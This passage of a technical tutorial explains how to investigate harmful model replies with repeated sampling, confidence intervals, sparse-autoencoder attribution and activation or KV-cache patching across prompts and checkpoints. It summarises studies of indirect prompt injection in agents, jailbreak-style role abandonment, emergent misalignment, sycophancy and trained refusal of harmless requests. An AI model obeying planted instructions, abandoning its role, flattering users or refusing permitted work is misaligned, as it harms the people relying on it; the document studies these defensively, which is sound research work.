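The same prompt and checkpoint can produce a harmful reply on one run and a harmless one on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one verdict (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). With the temperature fixed at 1.0, 13% to 24% did.

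Even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token, 5% to 12% of requests received mixed verdicts. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding differences on graphics processors. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote identical text in all five runs for only 17.6% of requests. The grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also sometimes gave different verdicts on identical replies. Larsen had a second model grade 35,005 of the replies. Claude judged 8.3% of them fully compliant and the second grader 5.6%, so changing graders between two cells could create an apparent effect of nearly three percentage points.

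The prompt and the checkpoint determine how likely a harmful reply is, but whether a particular reply is harmful depends on chance. If the incident prompt raises the harm rate from 0.1% to 5%, it accounts for nearly all of the risk, but 19 of 20 reruns will be harmless on average, so an investigator may wrongly rule the prompt out. An investigator can just as easily blame the prompt wrongly. If the rate is 20% with both the incident prompt and the benign one, an investigator who starts from a harmful reply and tries the benign prompt once will get a harmless reply four times in five, and may conclude that the incident prompt caused the harm.

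Setting the temperature to 0 removes chance from sampling, but it also changes the behaviour under study. If a model chooses a harmful opening 30% of the time and a refusal otherwise, it will always refuse at temperature 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises leaving the temperature unchanged. Where a single token settles the outcome, Miller recommends using that token's probability, which requires no sampling. The harm margin requires none either. For longer replies, sampling repeatedly reduces the effect of chance.

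*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), which combines sampling with activation patching, draws 30 replies per prompt. That is enough to find a common harm but not to rule out a rare one. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that all 30 replies are harmless is $(1-p)^{30}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

If none of 30 sampled replies is harmful, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate of harm is still about 9.5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 replies, all harmless, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A small sample can therefore mislead a reliance test. If 5% of replies were harmful before the patch, there is a 21% chance that 30 in a row will be harmless even if the patch did nothing.

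### Why intervals must include the choice of prompts

Drawing more replies to the same few prompts makes an estimate look more certain than it is. Suppose an investigator tests $N$ requests with $K$ replies each, and $p_x$ is the harm rate for request $x$. Following Miller's decomposition, the variance of the average harm rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\operatorname{Var}_x[p_x] + \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[p_x(1-p_x)]}{K}\right)$$

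The first term comes from differences between requests, and the second from differences between replies to the same request. Increasing $K$ shrinks only the second. In Miller's worked example, $p_x$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so the terms are 1/12 and 1/6 for a single reply. Even unlimited resampling would leave a third of that variance, which only more requests would reduce.

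Pooling all the replies as if they were independent is therefore a mistake. *GYROval* (2026), which measures cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction factor, $1 + \rho(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of replies per request and $\rho$ is the correlation between replies to the same request. In Miller's example $\rho$ is one third, so 30 replies to each of 10 requests carry about as much information as 28 independent replies.

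A two-stage bootstrap gives a 95% interval for the effect. The investigator draws requests at random with replacement, then draws replies within each chosen request, and recomputes the effect. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Rewordings of a request should stay together in the first draw. Each draw should apply to all four cells, because some requests are riskier than others on any checkpoint and the pairing cancels much of that variation. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) reports that two typical models had to differ by 11 points on a test of 164 coding problems before the gap was statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem, and averaging repeated answers, cut the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

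Wang allows one exception, when the only question is how a model behaves on a fixed set of prompts. In that case, only the variation between replies matters. For example, a claim that this exact incident prompt triggers the harm in 40% of runs needs an interval that accounts only for that variation. If the claim extends to requests of the same kind, the interval must also account for which requests were sampled.

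The bootstrap fails when no reply was harmful, because resampling zeros yields only zeros and an interval of zero width. In that case, the exact bound above is the right choice for a single prompt. Having few prompts is also a problem. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for the standard correction, and an investigation with five matched prompts is far below that. *Position* (2025), a critique of textbook error bars in model evaluation, favours a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate.

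### Estimating many patches at once

Ordinary patching needs a separate run for every site, and a long prompt in a large model has many thousands. *Attribution patching* estimates all of them from two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the margin with respect to every activation. For the activation $a$ at one site,

$$M(a_{\text{source}}) - M(a_{\text{target}}) \approx (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{target}}) \cdot \nabla_a M\,\big|_{a_{\text{target}}}$$

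This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes that the margin changes at a constant rate from the target's activation to the source's. *Conversations* (2025) applies it to the logit difference between a desired and an undesired token. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using such approximations to speed up the search in large models. Before relying on a highly ranked site, an investigator should run the actual patch there.

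*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, December 2025) uses the same approximation to examine harmful replies while holding both prompt and model fixed. They sampled one model repeatedly on prompts that sometimes led to bad replies, and paired bad and acceptable replies to the same prompt.

Instead of whole activations, they tested features from a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small selection of a large set of directions:

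$$a \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, also called a latent. Training keeps most $z_i$ at zero, so a latent often responds to a recognisable theme. OpenAI typically uses about 2 million latents.

Let $L$ be the log-loss of a completion $C$, which is $-S(C)$. Dupre la Tour and Mossing ask how much $L$ would rise if the activation $a_t$ at prompt token $t$ had only an average amount of direction $d_i$. With $\bar{a}$ as the average activation over many prompts and $d_i$ of length 1, this replacement moves the activation by $((\bar{a} - a_t)\cdot d_i)\,d_i$. A small move changes $L$ by roughly its dot product with the gradient $g_t$, so

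$$\Delta L_{i,t} \approx -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a})\cdot d_i\big)$$

The result is large when the model's state contains an unusual amount of the direction and that amount made $C$ more likely. The result is averaged over the prompt's tokens, the same quantity for the acceptable completion $C'$ is subtracted, and the difference is averaged over pairs.

The two completions share a prompt, so $a_t$ is the same for both and only the gradients differ. The method therefore ranks features of the model's state by how strongly they favour bad replies over acceptable ones. It cannot explain why one sampled reply was bad and another was not, because that difference came from sampling.

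The approximation fails where the gradient changes sharply between the actual and the average activation. Suppose a feature adds 10 to the logit of a token with a probability of 99.99%. The loss is almost flat there, so the estimated rise in log-loss from removing the feature is about 0.001, while the true rise is about 1.2.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first studied a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that had also begun to misbehave on unrelated topics. They collected 35 pairs of completions and kept the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution. They collected 148 pairs from a second model, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

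The researchers tested the latents by steering, which means adding or subtracting a latent's direction while the model writes. GPT-5 graded the results for the first case. In both cases, subtracting some of the latents made the faulty model behave better, and adding some of them made a separate, well-behaved model behave worse. The researchers compared these latents with the 100 whose activity differed most between the faulty and the well-behaved model. Fewer of those 100 could steer behaviour, and their average effect was smaller. So the largest internal change between two checkpoints may have little to do with the harm.

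The same latent ranked first in both cases. Its direction lies close to tokens such as "outrage" and "screaming", and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Adding it to the well-behaved models increased misaligned replies by 53% in the first case and undesirable validation by 40% in the second, so the feature can produce both faults. These increases are weaker evidence that it produced the original replies, because steering any model strongly towards incendiary language would probably earn its replies bad grades. Subtracting a latent from the faulty model comes closer to testing whether the model relies on it.

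This design cannot show whether the harm came from the prompt or from training, because neither varies within a pair. The wording of the requests may have activated the provocative feature, or fine-tuning may have made it more active on every request. Telling these apart would require measuring the feature, and the effect of removing it, under a benign comparison prompt and on an earlier checkpoint. The steering results suggest that training need not have created the feature, since a model without the fault already responded to it.

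Dupre la Tour and Mossing add that attribution seems to work best on completions that the model sampled. A logged harmful reply meets that condition for the incident checkpoint, which sampled it. The earlier checkpoint might never have written that reply, so its attribution scores for the same text would be harder to interpret.

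## Swapping activations between the incident prompt and a benign prompt

To find out what the incident prompt contributed, an investigator can keep the incident checkpoint fixed and copy activations between its runs on the incident prompt and on a benign prompt. This makes sense only if the two prompts lead to different amounts of harm. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3-4B was equally harmful with the malicious system prompt and with no system prompt, so there is no difference in harm for patching between those runs to explain. The model's harmfulness did differ between the malicious prompt and the safety prompt, so an investigator could use that pair instead.

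### One difference at a time

Suppose a chatbot answers a hostile post with abuse, and its system prompt includes the line "Match the tone of the post". An investigator who suspects that line can write a benign comparison prompt that changes it to "Match the length of the post" and keeps everything else, including the hostile post. Deleting the line instead would shift the position of every later token, and replacing it with "Ignore the tone of the post" would add an instruction that wasn't in the original.

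Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these finds the parts of the model that handle who the person is. It misses any part that represents only that the answer should be a country, because that part is in the same state in both runs. In the chatbot example, both prompts contain the hostile post, so swapping activations between them can't show where the model processes the hostility. Finding that requires a second pair of prompts, in which the benign prompt keeps the tone line but replaces the hostile post with a friendly one.

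The choice of which words to change can determine which components patching finds. Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 small with the sentences about John, Mary and the book. When they changed the giver's name, patching missed most of the three attention heads that copy the answer into the output. When they instead changed the two names in the opening clause, nearly every variant of patching found all three. An investigator should therefore build several prompt pairs for each suspected cause, which also guards against quirks of wording.

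### Lining up the tokens

Before copying a state, the investigator has to know which positions in the two prompts correspond. The simplest way to ensure this is to give both prompts the same number of tokens. "Tone" and "length" are each a single token in most vocabularies, so swapping one for the other keeps every other word in the same position. Zhang and Nanda recommend this kind of replacement. Where it is impossible, they allow adding random noise to the initial vectors of the key words instead, but they warn that noise can put the model into states unlike any that occurred in training.

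Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, built 100 pairs of prompts, matched in length. In the pair they print, both prompts have 55 tokens. One asks about the weather, the other asks for a sum, and the model only has to name the right tool. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the weather prompt into the same position in the arithmetic prompt. In the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B, copying at layer 16 changed none of the 100 choices, and copying at layer 18 changed all of them. In controls on a smaller Qwen model, the state from the paired prompt moved the difference between the two tools' logits by 25.5, a random direction moved it by −0.87, and patches at other positions moved it by less than 0.18.

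Some results of such a sweep are certain in advance, which makes them good checks on the code. Both runs are identical up to the first token that differs, so a patch before that token does nothing. Replacing the changed tokens' vectors before the first layer turns the target prompt into the source prompt. Replacing the last position's residual stream after the final layer gives exactly the source run's next-token prediction. The new information comes from the patches in between, which show the route by which attention carries the difference from the changed words to the end of the prompt. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the 100% at the last layers was guaranteed, so the finding was the jump about ten layers earlier.

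If the prompts differ in length, the investigator needs to align their positions, and can do so by matching the ends of the system prompts, matching each template marker with its counterpart, and counting back from the end for everything after the edit. The investigator can usually patch a residual-stream vector into a different position, because models such as Qwen and Llama apply position inside attention. This doesn't work for cached keys, which already encode their original position. Tokens that appear in only one prompt have no counterpart, so the investigator can patch only the positions after them.

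Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, used the most cautious version of this approach. He gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with a one-word answer, with and without a line that forbade that word. He then copied states from the run without the line into the run with it. Because the extra line made one prompt longer, he patched only the position where the answer begins. His sample of 250 prompts had 125 failures, where the model used the forbidden word anyway, and 125 successes.

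Patches at layers 0 to 17 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. Rana explains that later layers can still read the instruction from other positions, so an early patch at the end of the prompt removes very little. For the same reason, a sweep that covers only the last token cannot show that the early layers are irrelevant.

In the successes, the patch raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 up to layer 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. Layer 27 is the last, so 0.38 is the average difference in that probability between the two prompts. The patch undid 63% of the instruction's effect at layer 26, but less than a fifth at layer 25. At this position, most of the suppression therefore appears in the last two layers.

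In the failures, the patch lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the instruction had made the forbidden word more likely. This effect is real but probably not typical. Rana drew equal numbers of prompts from five bands, defined by how likely the word was without the instruction. In his full set of 2,500 prompts, 438 of the 624 failures fell in the top band, where the instruction still lowered the word's probability by 0.19 on average. An average over pairs can hide opposite effects, so an investigator should also look at each pair.

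### Running and scoring the patches

The investigator next runs both prompts without a patch, saves the activations and records the two scores. Small mistakes at this step can invalidate the later results. In the first version of Rana's paper, each patch reused a cached state that earlier patches had altered. He reran the experiments with a fresh pass for every patch and checked that patching nothing reproduced the original probability exactly. He also found that processing the same prompt in different batches gave probabilities that differed by a median of 0.003 and a maximum of 0.18. Both runs should therefore use the same batch size and numerical precision.

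The investigator then patches one site at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and position, and moving to attention heads or single neurons only where patching the stream has an effect. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared patching single layers with patching windows of three, five or ten layers together. The peak effect of a window was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. They recommend trying single layers first, and windows only if the single-layer effects are small, because a window's effect can be attributed only to the window as a whole.

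In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 17 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same queries with and without a system prompt, and measured how much the prompt changed the activations in each layer. Then, on 10 coding queries per model, they copied activations from the run without the system prompt into the run with it. They patched the five layers that had changed most together, then did the same with the five that had changed least, and measured the share of lines in the reply that looked like code. Patching the most-changed layers altered that share more than patching the least-changed layers in 16 of the 17 models, though the required margin was only 0.01. In the three largest models, patching the most-changed layers altered the share by more than 0.42, compared with less than 0.03 for the least-changed layers.

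The comparison is weaker than it looks because, at the layers that changed least, the patch mostly replaced a state with a very similar one and so could hardly have had much effect. Usama and Chang also found that safety prompts noticeably changed only 7.3% of layers, compared with 50.3% for prompts that assign a persona, and they argue that this helps explain why jailbreaks work. But their patching test scored code, so it provides no causal evidence about safety prompts.

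The ratio $R$ is the change a patch makes in the harm margin divided by the gap between the two unpatched runs. It measures the share of the prompt effect restored when the patch goes into the benign run, or the share removed when it goes into the incident run. For example, if the margin is +3 under the incident prompt and −5 under the benign one, the gap is 8. If copying the incident state into the benign run raises the margin to +1, the patch restores 6/8, or 75%, of the effect. If copying the benign state into the incident run lowers the margin to +1, the patch removes 2/8, or 25%. For a set of prompt pairs, averaging the changes and the gaps separately before dividing is safer because it keeps a single pair with a tiny gap from dominating the result.

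### Why the two directions can disagree

The two shares can differ because the first comes from a test of sufficiency and the second from a test of reliance. Heimersheim and Nanda call these tests denoising and noising, and use two simple circuits to explain the difference.

Suppose the incident prompt contains a tone instruction and a hostile post, the benign prompt has neither, and the chatbot turns abusive only when both are present. Copying the activations that carry the tone instruction into the benign run does nothing, because the post there is friendly, but removing them from the incident run stops the abuse. Now suppose instead that the system prompt contains an instruction to be abusive, the user also asks for abuse, and either is enough. Copying the activations that carry the system prompt's instruction into the benign run produces abuse, but removing them from the incident run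 changes nothing, because the activations that carry the user's request are still there.

| | Harm needs A and B | A or B is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A from the harmful run into the harmless one | No harm | Harm |
| Replace A in the harmful run with its harmless counterpart | Harm stops | Harm continues |

Sufficiency tests alone would miss both causes in the first case, and reliance tests alone would miss both in the second. The Alignment Forum post *how to think about activation patching* adds that when many attention heads carry the same information, copying in any one can restore the behaviour even though the model doesn't need that particular head. The 75% and 25% in the example above would fit that pattern, and replacing A and B together in the harmful run would confirm it.

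The choice of benign prompt also affects the result. If the benign prompt changes only the tone line and keeps the hostile post, B is present in both runs, so copying A alone now produces the abuse. Calling a patch "sufficient" therefore means it is sufficient in combination with everything the two prompts share.

Late sites pass sufficiency tests easily. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. With random words as the comparison prompt, a reliance test identifies the head, the neuron and both words, but a sufficiency test identifies only the neuron, because its saved value already reflects everything before it. To learn which parts feed which, they recommend *path patching*, which sends the copied state to only one chosen later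 component while the rest of the model continues with the original.

Reliance tests can understate a head's contribution because some models contain backup heads that take over when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss. A reliance test would then show only about 30% of the original head's contribution, so a small effect does not rule out a site. A large effect can also mislead, because a patch may stop the harm by making the model refuse far too many requests. In *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreak failures, patches that corrected harmful replies could also cause strong regressions on closely related benign prompts, even when scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. Running the same patch on some harmless requests would reveal this problem.

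### Matched states and average states

Yu and colleagues tested both directions in a setting close to an incident, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office tasks while some of the text they read contains planted instructions. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because it reaches the model through a document or a tool's output instead of the user's message. Each pair of runs shared the user's task and the format of the tool output, but the agent followed the planted instruction in one run and ignored it in the other.

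The patch replaced the activation at the last token before the agent's next action. At layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B, patching an activation from a hijacked run into resisted runs raised the attack's success rate to 65.4%, and the reverse swap lowered it to 15.2% in hijacked runs. If the runs would have had the same outcomes again without patching, the first swap restored about 65% of the attack's effect and the reverse swap removed about 85%.

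For the resisted runs, Yu and colleagues report success rates of 5.6% with a random direction, 6.1% with a random state from the same layer, and 7.5% with a patch at another position. This is good evidence that the hijacked state carried something specific, since random damage seldom makes an agent carry out an attacker's goal. These controls matter more for the reverse swap, because almost any damage could stop an attack.

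A swap of the whole state also carries every difference between the two runs, as they point out. In the tool-choice experiment they narrowed it by copying only the part along one direction $d$, a vector of length 1:

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + \big(d \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})\big)\, d$$

They had estimated $d$ from other prompts, where the same words appeared either as an instruction to follow or as text to process. At layers 18 to 22, this part alone changed 82% to 98% of tool choices, while the rest of the state changed 4% to 7%. This is a little puzzling because both prompts in a tool-choice pair contain instructions to follow and differ only in the tool they call for. The direction may therefore represent more than whether text is an instruction or material to process.

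In longer agent runs, patching a single position may not be enough, so an investigator can conclude little if patching one token changes nothing. Yu and colleagues also tried edits that need no source run and only reduce the state's component along a direction typical of hijacked runs. At layer 20, these edits cut attack success from 84% to 31% when applied at the last token before the action and to 28% when applied across the planted text, but only to 83% at a random token. At layer 24, editing one position left success at 84% in runs of three or more steps. Across all runs, editing one position at that layer reduced success to 54%, while editing the whole tool output reduced it to 32%.

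In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used average states instead of matched ones. They assigned five models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the role of a customer service agent and gave them 300 test queries, many of which told the model to abandon that role. When a model complied, they replaced its state at the last prompt token with the average state from runs where it had resisted. At the best layer, this reversed the outcome in 77% to 92% of cases. In Qwen3-4B, their main test model, patches had little effect up to layer 18 of 36 and the largest effect at layer 24. Yet a simple classifier trained on the activations could tell attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer.

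Wen and colleagues describe this as a model that knows early and acts late. Part of the delay may come from where they patched, since, as Rana explains, the early layers at the last token hold only a fraction of the information in the prompt. At layer 24, replacing the whole residual stream reversed 90.5% of cases, while replacing either the attention output or the multilayer perceptron output alone reversed 21%. The signal mostly arrives from earlier layers, so a patch can work at a site where the model computes very little of the decision.

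An average state cannot isolate one suspected cause, because the prompts it was averaged over differ in many ways from the prompt under investigation. Wen and colleagues compared several replacement states on prompts that sometimes led to compliance and sometimes to resistance. The average resistant state raised the chance of resistance from 0.57 to 0.93, about as much as a resistant state with matching content, which raised it to 0.87. The average compliant state left it at 0.54, and random noise of the same size cut it to 0.15.

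The patch did much worse in other settings. On two public collections of attacks with more varied wording, it reversed only 12% of cases, against 1% for random noise. For attacks hidden in retrieved documents on 300 topics, the patch and noise both reversed 43% at the last layer. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the variety of topics, which they say obscures the difference between complying and resisting. In agent tasks, including some from AgentDojo, the average state did no better than noise at any layer, whereas Yu and colleagues got large effects from matched runs. This contrast favours matched pairs, but it is suggestive at best, because Wen and colleagues used a different model, Mistral-7B, and had only 46 successful attacks to work with.

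One of their controls, which patches in the average state from benign questions, is closer to what an incident investigator would do. For disguised attacks, it reversed 42% of cases at layer 30, while the average resistant state reversed 96.5%. A resistant state probably contains an active tendency to refuse, while a benign state merely lacks the attack. An investigator who patches from a benign prompt should therefore expect the smaller effect. A patch that works by adding a refusal doesn't prove that the incident prompt caused the harm.

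| Experiment | Matched pairs? | What it measured | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, tool choice | Yes, of equal length | Which of two tools the model names | No |
| Yu and colleagues, agent runs | Yes, by task and tool-output format | Whether the agent completes the attacker's goal | Yes, in simulation |
| Wen and colleagues | No, an average state, with one matched check | Whether the model abandons its assigned role | Not as such |
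| Rana | Yes, but of unequal length | Probability of a forbidden word | No |
| Usama and Chang | Same query with and without a system prompt | Share of lines that look like code | No |

### One checkpoint at a time

All of these patches held the weights fixed at the incident checkpoint, so they cover only two of the four combinations of prompt and checkpoint. They can locate where the difference between two prompts takes effect in that model, but they cannot show whether another checkpoint would have reacted to the prompts the same way.

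Wen and colleagues gave the same prompts to Qwen3-4B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A classifier could pick out the attacks perfectly from the first layer of either model, but the untuned model complied with 65% of them and the tuned model with 28%. Patching the tuned model could not have predicted the untuned model's rate.

A patch that removes 100% of the effect can also be misread as showing that the prompt alone caused the harm. The share removed is a fraction of the prompt's effect on one checkpoint, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing the checkpoint. If the harm needed both the incident prompt and a recent change in training, swapping in activations from the benign prompt would stop it every time, but so would rolling back to a checkpoint from before that change.

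## Swapping activations between an earlier and a later checkpoint

An investigator can find out what a change in the model contributed by keeping the incident prompt fixed and swapping activations between the earlier and later checkpoints. As with a pair of prompts, this is worth doing only if the checkpoints differ in how much harm they produce.

### Same tokens, two sets of weights

The investigator runs both checkpoints on the exact tokens of the incident prompt, including template markers, and saves the activations. The investigator then reruns one checkpoint on the same tokens with a saved activation from the other copied in. Copying from the incident checkpoint into the earlier one is the sufficiency test, and copying the other way is the reliance test.

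The positions line up because both runs use the same tokens, but the activations diverge at the first token, starting from the first layer that training altered. By contrast, two prompts run on one checkpoint have identical activations up to the first changed word. Two checks on the code are still available. Patching a checkpoint with its own activations must change nothing. And if training did not change the final conversion to token scores, replacing the last position's residual stream after the final layer with the source checkpoint's must give exactly the source checkpoint's next-token prediction.

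The investigator can swap a single residual-stream vector, the output of one attention head, or the keys and values in the KV cache. Swapping the residual stream after layer $l$ at every position is a much larger change, because it produces a hybrid run, like Zhou's, made of the source's first $l$ layers and the target's remaining ones.

Swapping activations requires two models with the same architecture and vocabulary, so that each vector, layer and token has a counterpart. The models should also come from the same training line. If someone shuffled the order of the numbers in a model's residual stream and rearranged every weight matrix to match, the shuffled model would give the same replies, but a vector copied from one model to the other would have its numbers in the wrong places. Two models trained from different random starting weights can differ in this way and in many others. Fine-tuning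 starts from existing weights and usually changes them only a little, so a direction in the residual stream tends to keep its meaning.

A developer who replaces a chatbot with a model trained from scratch can therefore compare the two models' replies but is unlikely to learn anything from patching between them. A new chat template causes a milder problem. If the incident checkpoint uses marker tokens that the earlier one wasn't trained on, the earlier checkpoint's states at those tokens may mean very little.

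### Whether a copied state still works

A checkpoint may not be able to use another checkpoint's activations, even if both come from the same line of training. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this and introduced the method under the name cross-model activation patching. The task described the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and then asked what one of them contained. Meta's Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, reached 82%, although the task involves no arithmetic.

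Prakash and colleagues traced the skill in Llama-7B to 72 attention heads. With all other heads disabled, these 72 gave 73% accuracy in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B, so the fine-tuned models still relied mostly on the same heads. The researchers then gave Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model the same input and copied head outputs from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the heads that retrieve the object's name raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's full accuracy. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass along the object's position also raised accuracy substantially.

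The position heads are the more informative result because the name-fetching heads already hold the answer, and late sites pass sufficiency tests easily. Prakash and colleagues didn't copy states from Llama-7B into the fine-tuned models, so they didn't test whether those models relied on the improved heads.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) swapped activations in both directions between pretrained Llama and Mistral models and their post-trained versions. Post-training here covers instruction tuning and any later stages. Within each model, they also copied states from a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", into a false one about Seattle and measured the shift from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The positions and layers where this worked hardly changed with post-training. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the maps of effective sites before and after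 post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher.

The states were less interchangeable than the maps suggest. When Du and colleagues repeated the test across models, states from the pretrained model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse swap often failed. They conclude that post-training kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

A failed sufficiency test is hard to interpret. If copying a state from the incident checkpoint into the earlier one produces no harmful output, the state may not contain what caused the harm, or it may contain it in a form the earlier checkpoint cannot use. To help tell these apart, the investigator can run a positive control by copying states for a harmless behaviour that both checkpoints share, at the same layers and positions, and checking whether they produce that behaviour in the earlier checkpoint.

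*Alignment is Localized* found what looks like the opposite asymmetry. It patched one layer at a time between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using 80 pairs of replies in which people had preferred one. Copying the tuned model's states into the original model strengthened the original's preference for the preferred reply, mostly in the middle layers, while copying in the other direction did very little. Random noise and self-patches had almost no effect. Both findings can be true, because Du and colleagues tested whether a state that encodes a fact remains usable, while *Alignment is Localized* tested whether a change in preferences transfers with the copied state.

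The second result is weak evidence, though, because it comes from one small pair of models and some of the details are odd. The paper's regression links layer 8 to better preferences, but the coefficient is negative (−0.18), so larger differences between the models at that layer went with smaller gains. The small effect in the late layers is also puzzling. If each patch covered every position, patching the last layer should have given the original model nearly the same preferences as the tuned one. An effect near zero there would mean that the two models' preferences barely differed on these pairs, so the large effect in the middle layers could not come simply from transferring the tuned model's preferences.

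### Processing the prompt with one checkpoint and writing with the other

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) reports the most thorough cross-checkpoint experiment so far. Later tokens draw on earlier ones through the KV cache, so swapping the cache between checkpoints separates how training changed the model's processing of earlier text from how it changed the model's prediction of the next word.

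Let $H_{rg}$ be the rate of a behaviour when checkpoint $r$ fills the cache and checkpoint $g$ uses it to generate the reply, with 0 for the model before fine-tuning and 1 for the model after. $H_{00}$ and $H_{11}$ are the rates when each model uses its own cache. $H_{10}$ is the rate in the sufficiency test, where the original model generates the reply from the fine-tuned model's cache, and $H_{01}$ is the rate in the reliance test, where the fine-tuned model generates it from the original model's cache.

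Loos and Eberle replaced three different amounts of the cache:

| Cache replaced | What the target model still does |
|---|---|
| The prompt except its last token | Processes the last prompt token and the whole reply itself |
| The whole prompt | Chooses the first word, then processes its own reply |
| The prompt and the reply | Chooses every word, but the source model's keys and values replace its own once each word is written |

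In all three cases, the target model's weights generate every word. So when the original model gives a harmful reply after receiving the fine-tuned model's cache, the original weights generated the harmful words.

Loos and Eberle tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, all already trained as assistants. They fine-tuned each on 12 behaviours, one at a time, using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to add to them. Each behaviour had between 43 and 150 test prompts, and they sampled 20 replies per prompt, so every rate is calculated from 860 to 3,000 replies. They computed confidence intervals by resampling prompts, as Miller recommends.

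Four of the behaviours were conventions: always answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only a number. Another four were dispositions: sycophancy and three forms of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad advice about one subject (here medicine, finance or extreme sports) makes it misbehave on unrelated topics. The last four were capabilities: turning shipping records into a house format, parsing sentences into labelled trees, and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols.

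The fine-tuned cache produced the conventions in the original model in most cases, although lower-case writing in Qwen2.5 reached only about 48%. It also produced the dispositions to a substantial degree, as long as it covered at least the whole prompt. Of the capabilities, it produced only some of the phonetic transcription. Swapping the original model's cache into the fine-tuned models mostly removed the conventions and dispositions but affected the capabilities much less. The exception was swapping the entire cache, which badly disrupted the shipping records and the parsing, where some replies collapsed into repetition.

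The medical case is the closest to an incident. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers to 7.2% of open-ended questions outside medicine, up from zero before the training, according to a grading model. When the original model wrote its replies using the fine-tuned model's full cache, the rate was 4.8%. The cache alone thus reproduced two thirds of the harm in a model never trained on the bad advice. The exact fraction is uncertain because both rates are low and the number of prompts is modest, but a rise from zero to nearly 5% is hard to attribute to chance at this sample size.

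Loos and Eberle sort their results by whether the fine-tuned cache is sufficient for the behaviour and whether the fine-tuned model relies on it:

| | The model relies on its cache | The model does not rely on its cache |
|---|---|---|
| The cache is sufficient | German, refusal, lower case, sycophancy, misalignment, and step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
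| The cache is insufficient | Misalignment in the Qwen models, if the last prompt token is left out | Shipping records, parsing, phonetic transcription |

Behaviours in the top left cell changed mainly because fine-tuning changed how the model processes earlier text. Those in the bottom right cell depend on using the fine-tuned weights while the response is being written. Behaviours in the bottom left cell need both, and for those in the top right cell either is enough. Llama's reasoning may be in the top right cell simply because the original Llama already reasoned step by step at a noticeable rate despite being told not to.

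The contrast with capabilities plausibly arises because the original Qwen can already write German and give terrible advice, so the cache only has to trigger these behaviors. The house format for shipping records appears only in the fine-tuning data, so the original weights can't produce it. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning for behaviors the model is already capable of acts like steering that the model has learned to apply to itself through the prompt's internal states. They also note that other researchers have built caches that do carry new skills, so their result concerns what ordinary fine-tuning puts into the cache, not what a cache can hold.

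If this pattern holds for deployed models, copying the later checkpoint's cache into an earlier one should also carry over flattery or abuse, because earlier checkpoints can usually produce both. A harm that requires a newly learned skill, such as writing a working attack on some piece of software, would more likely depend on the later checkpoint's weights.

### How the training method changes the result

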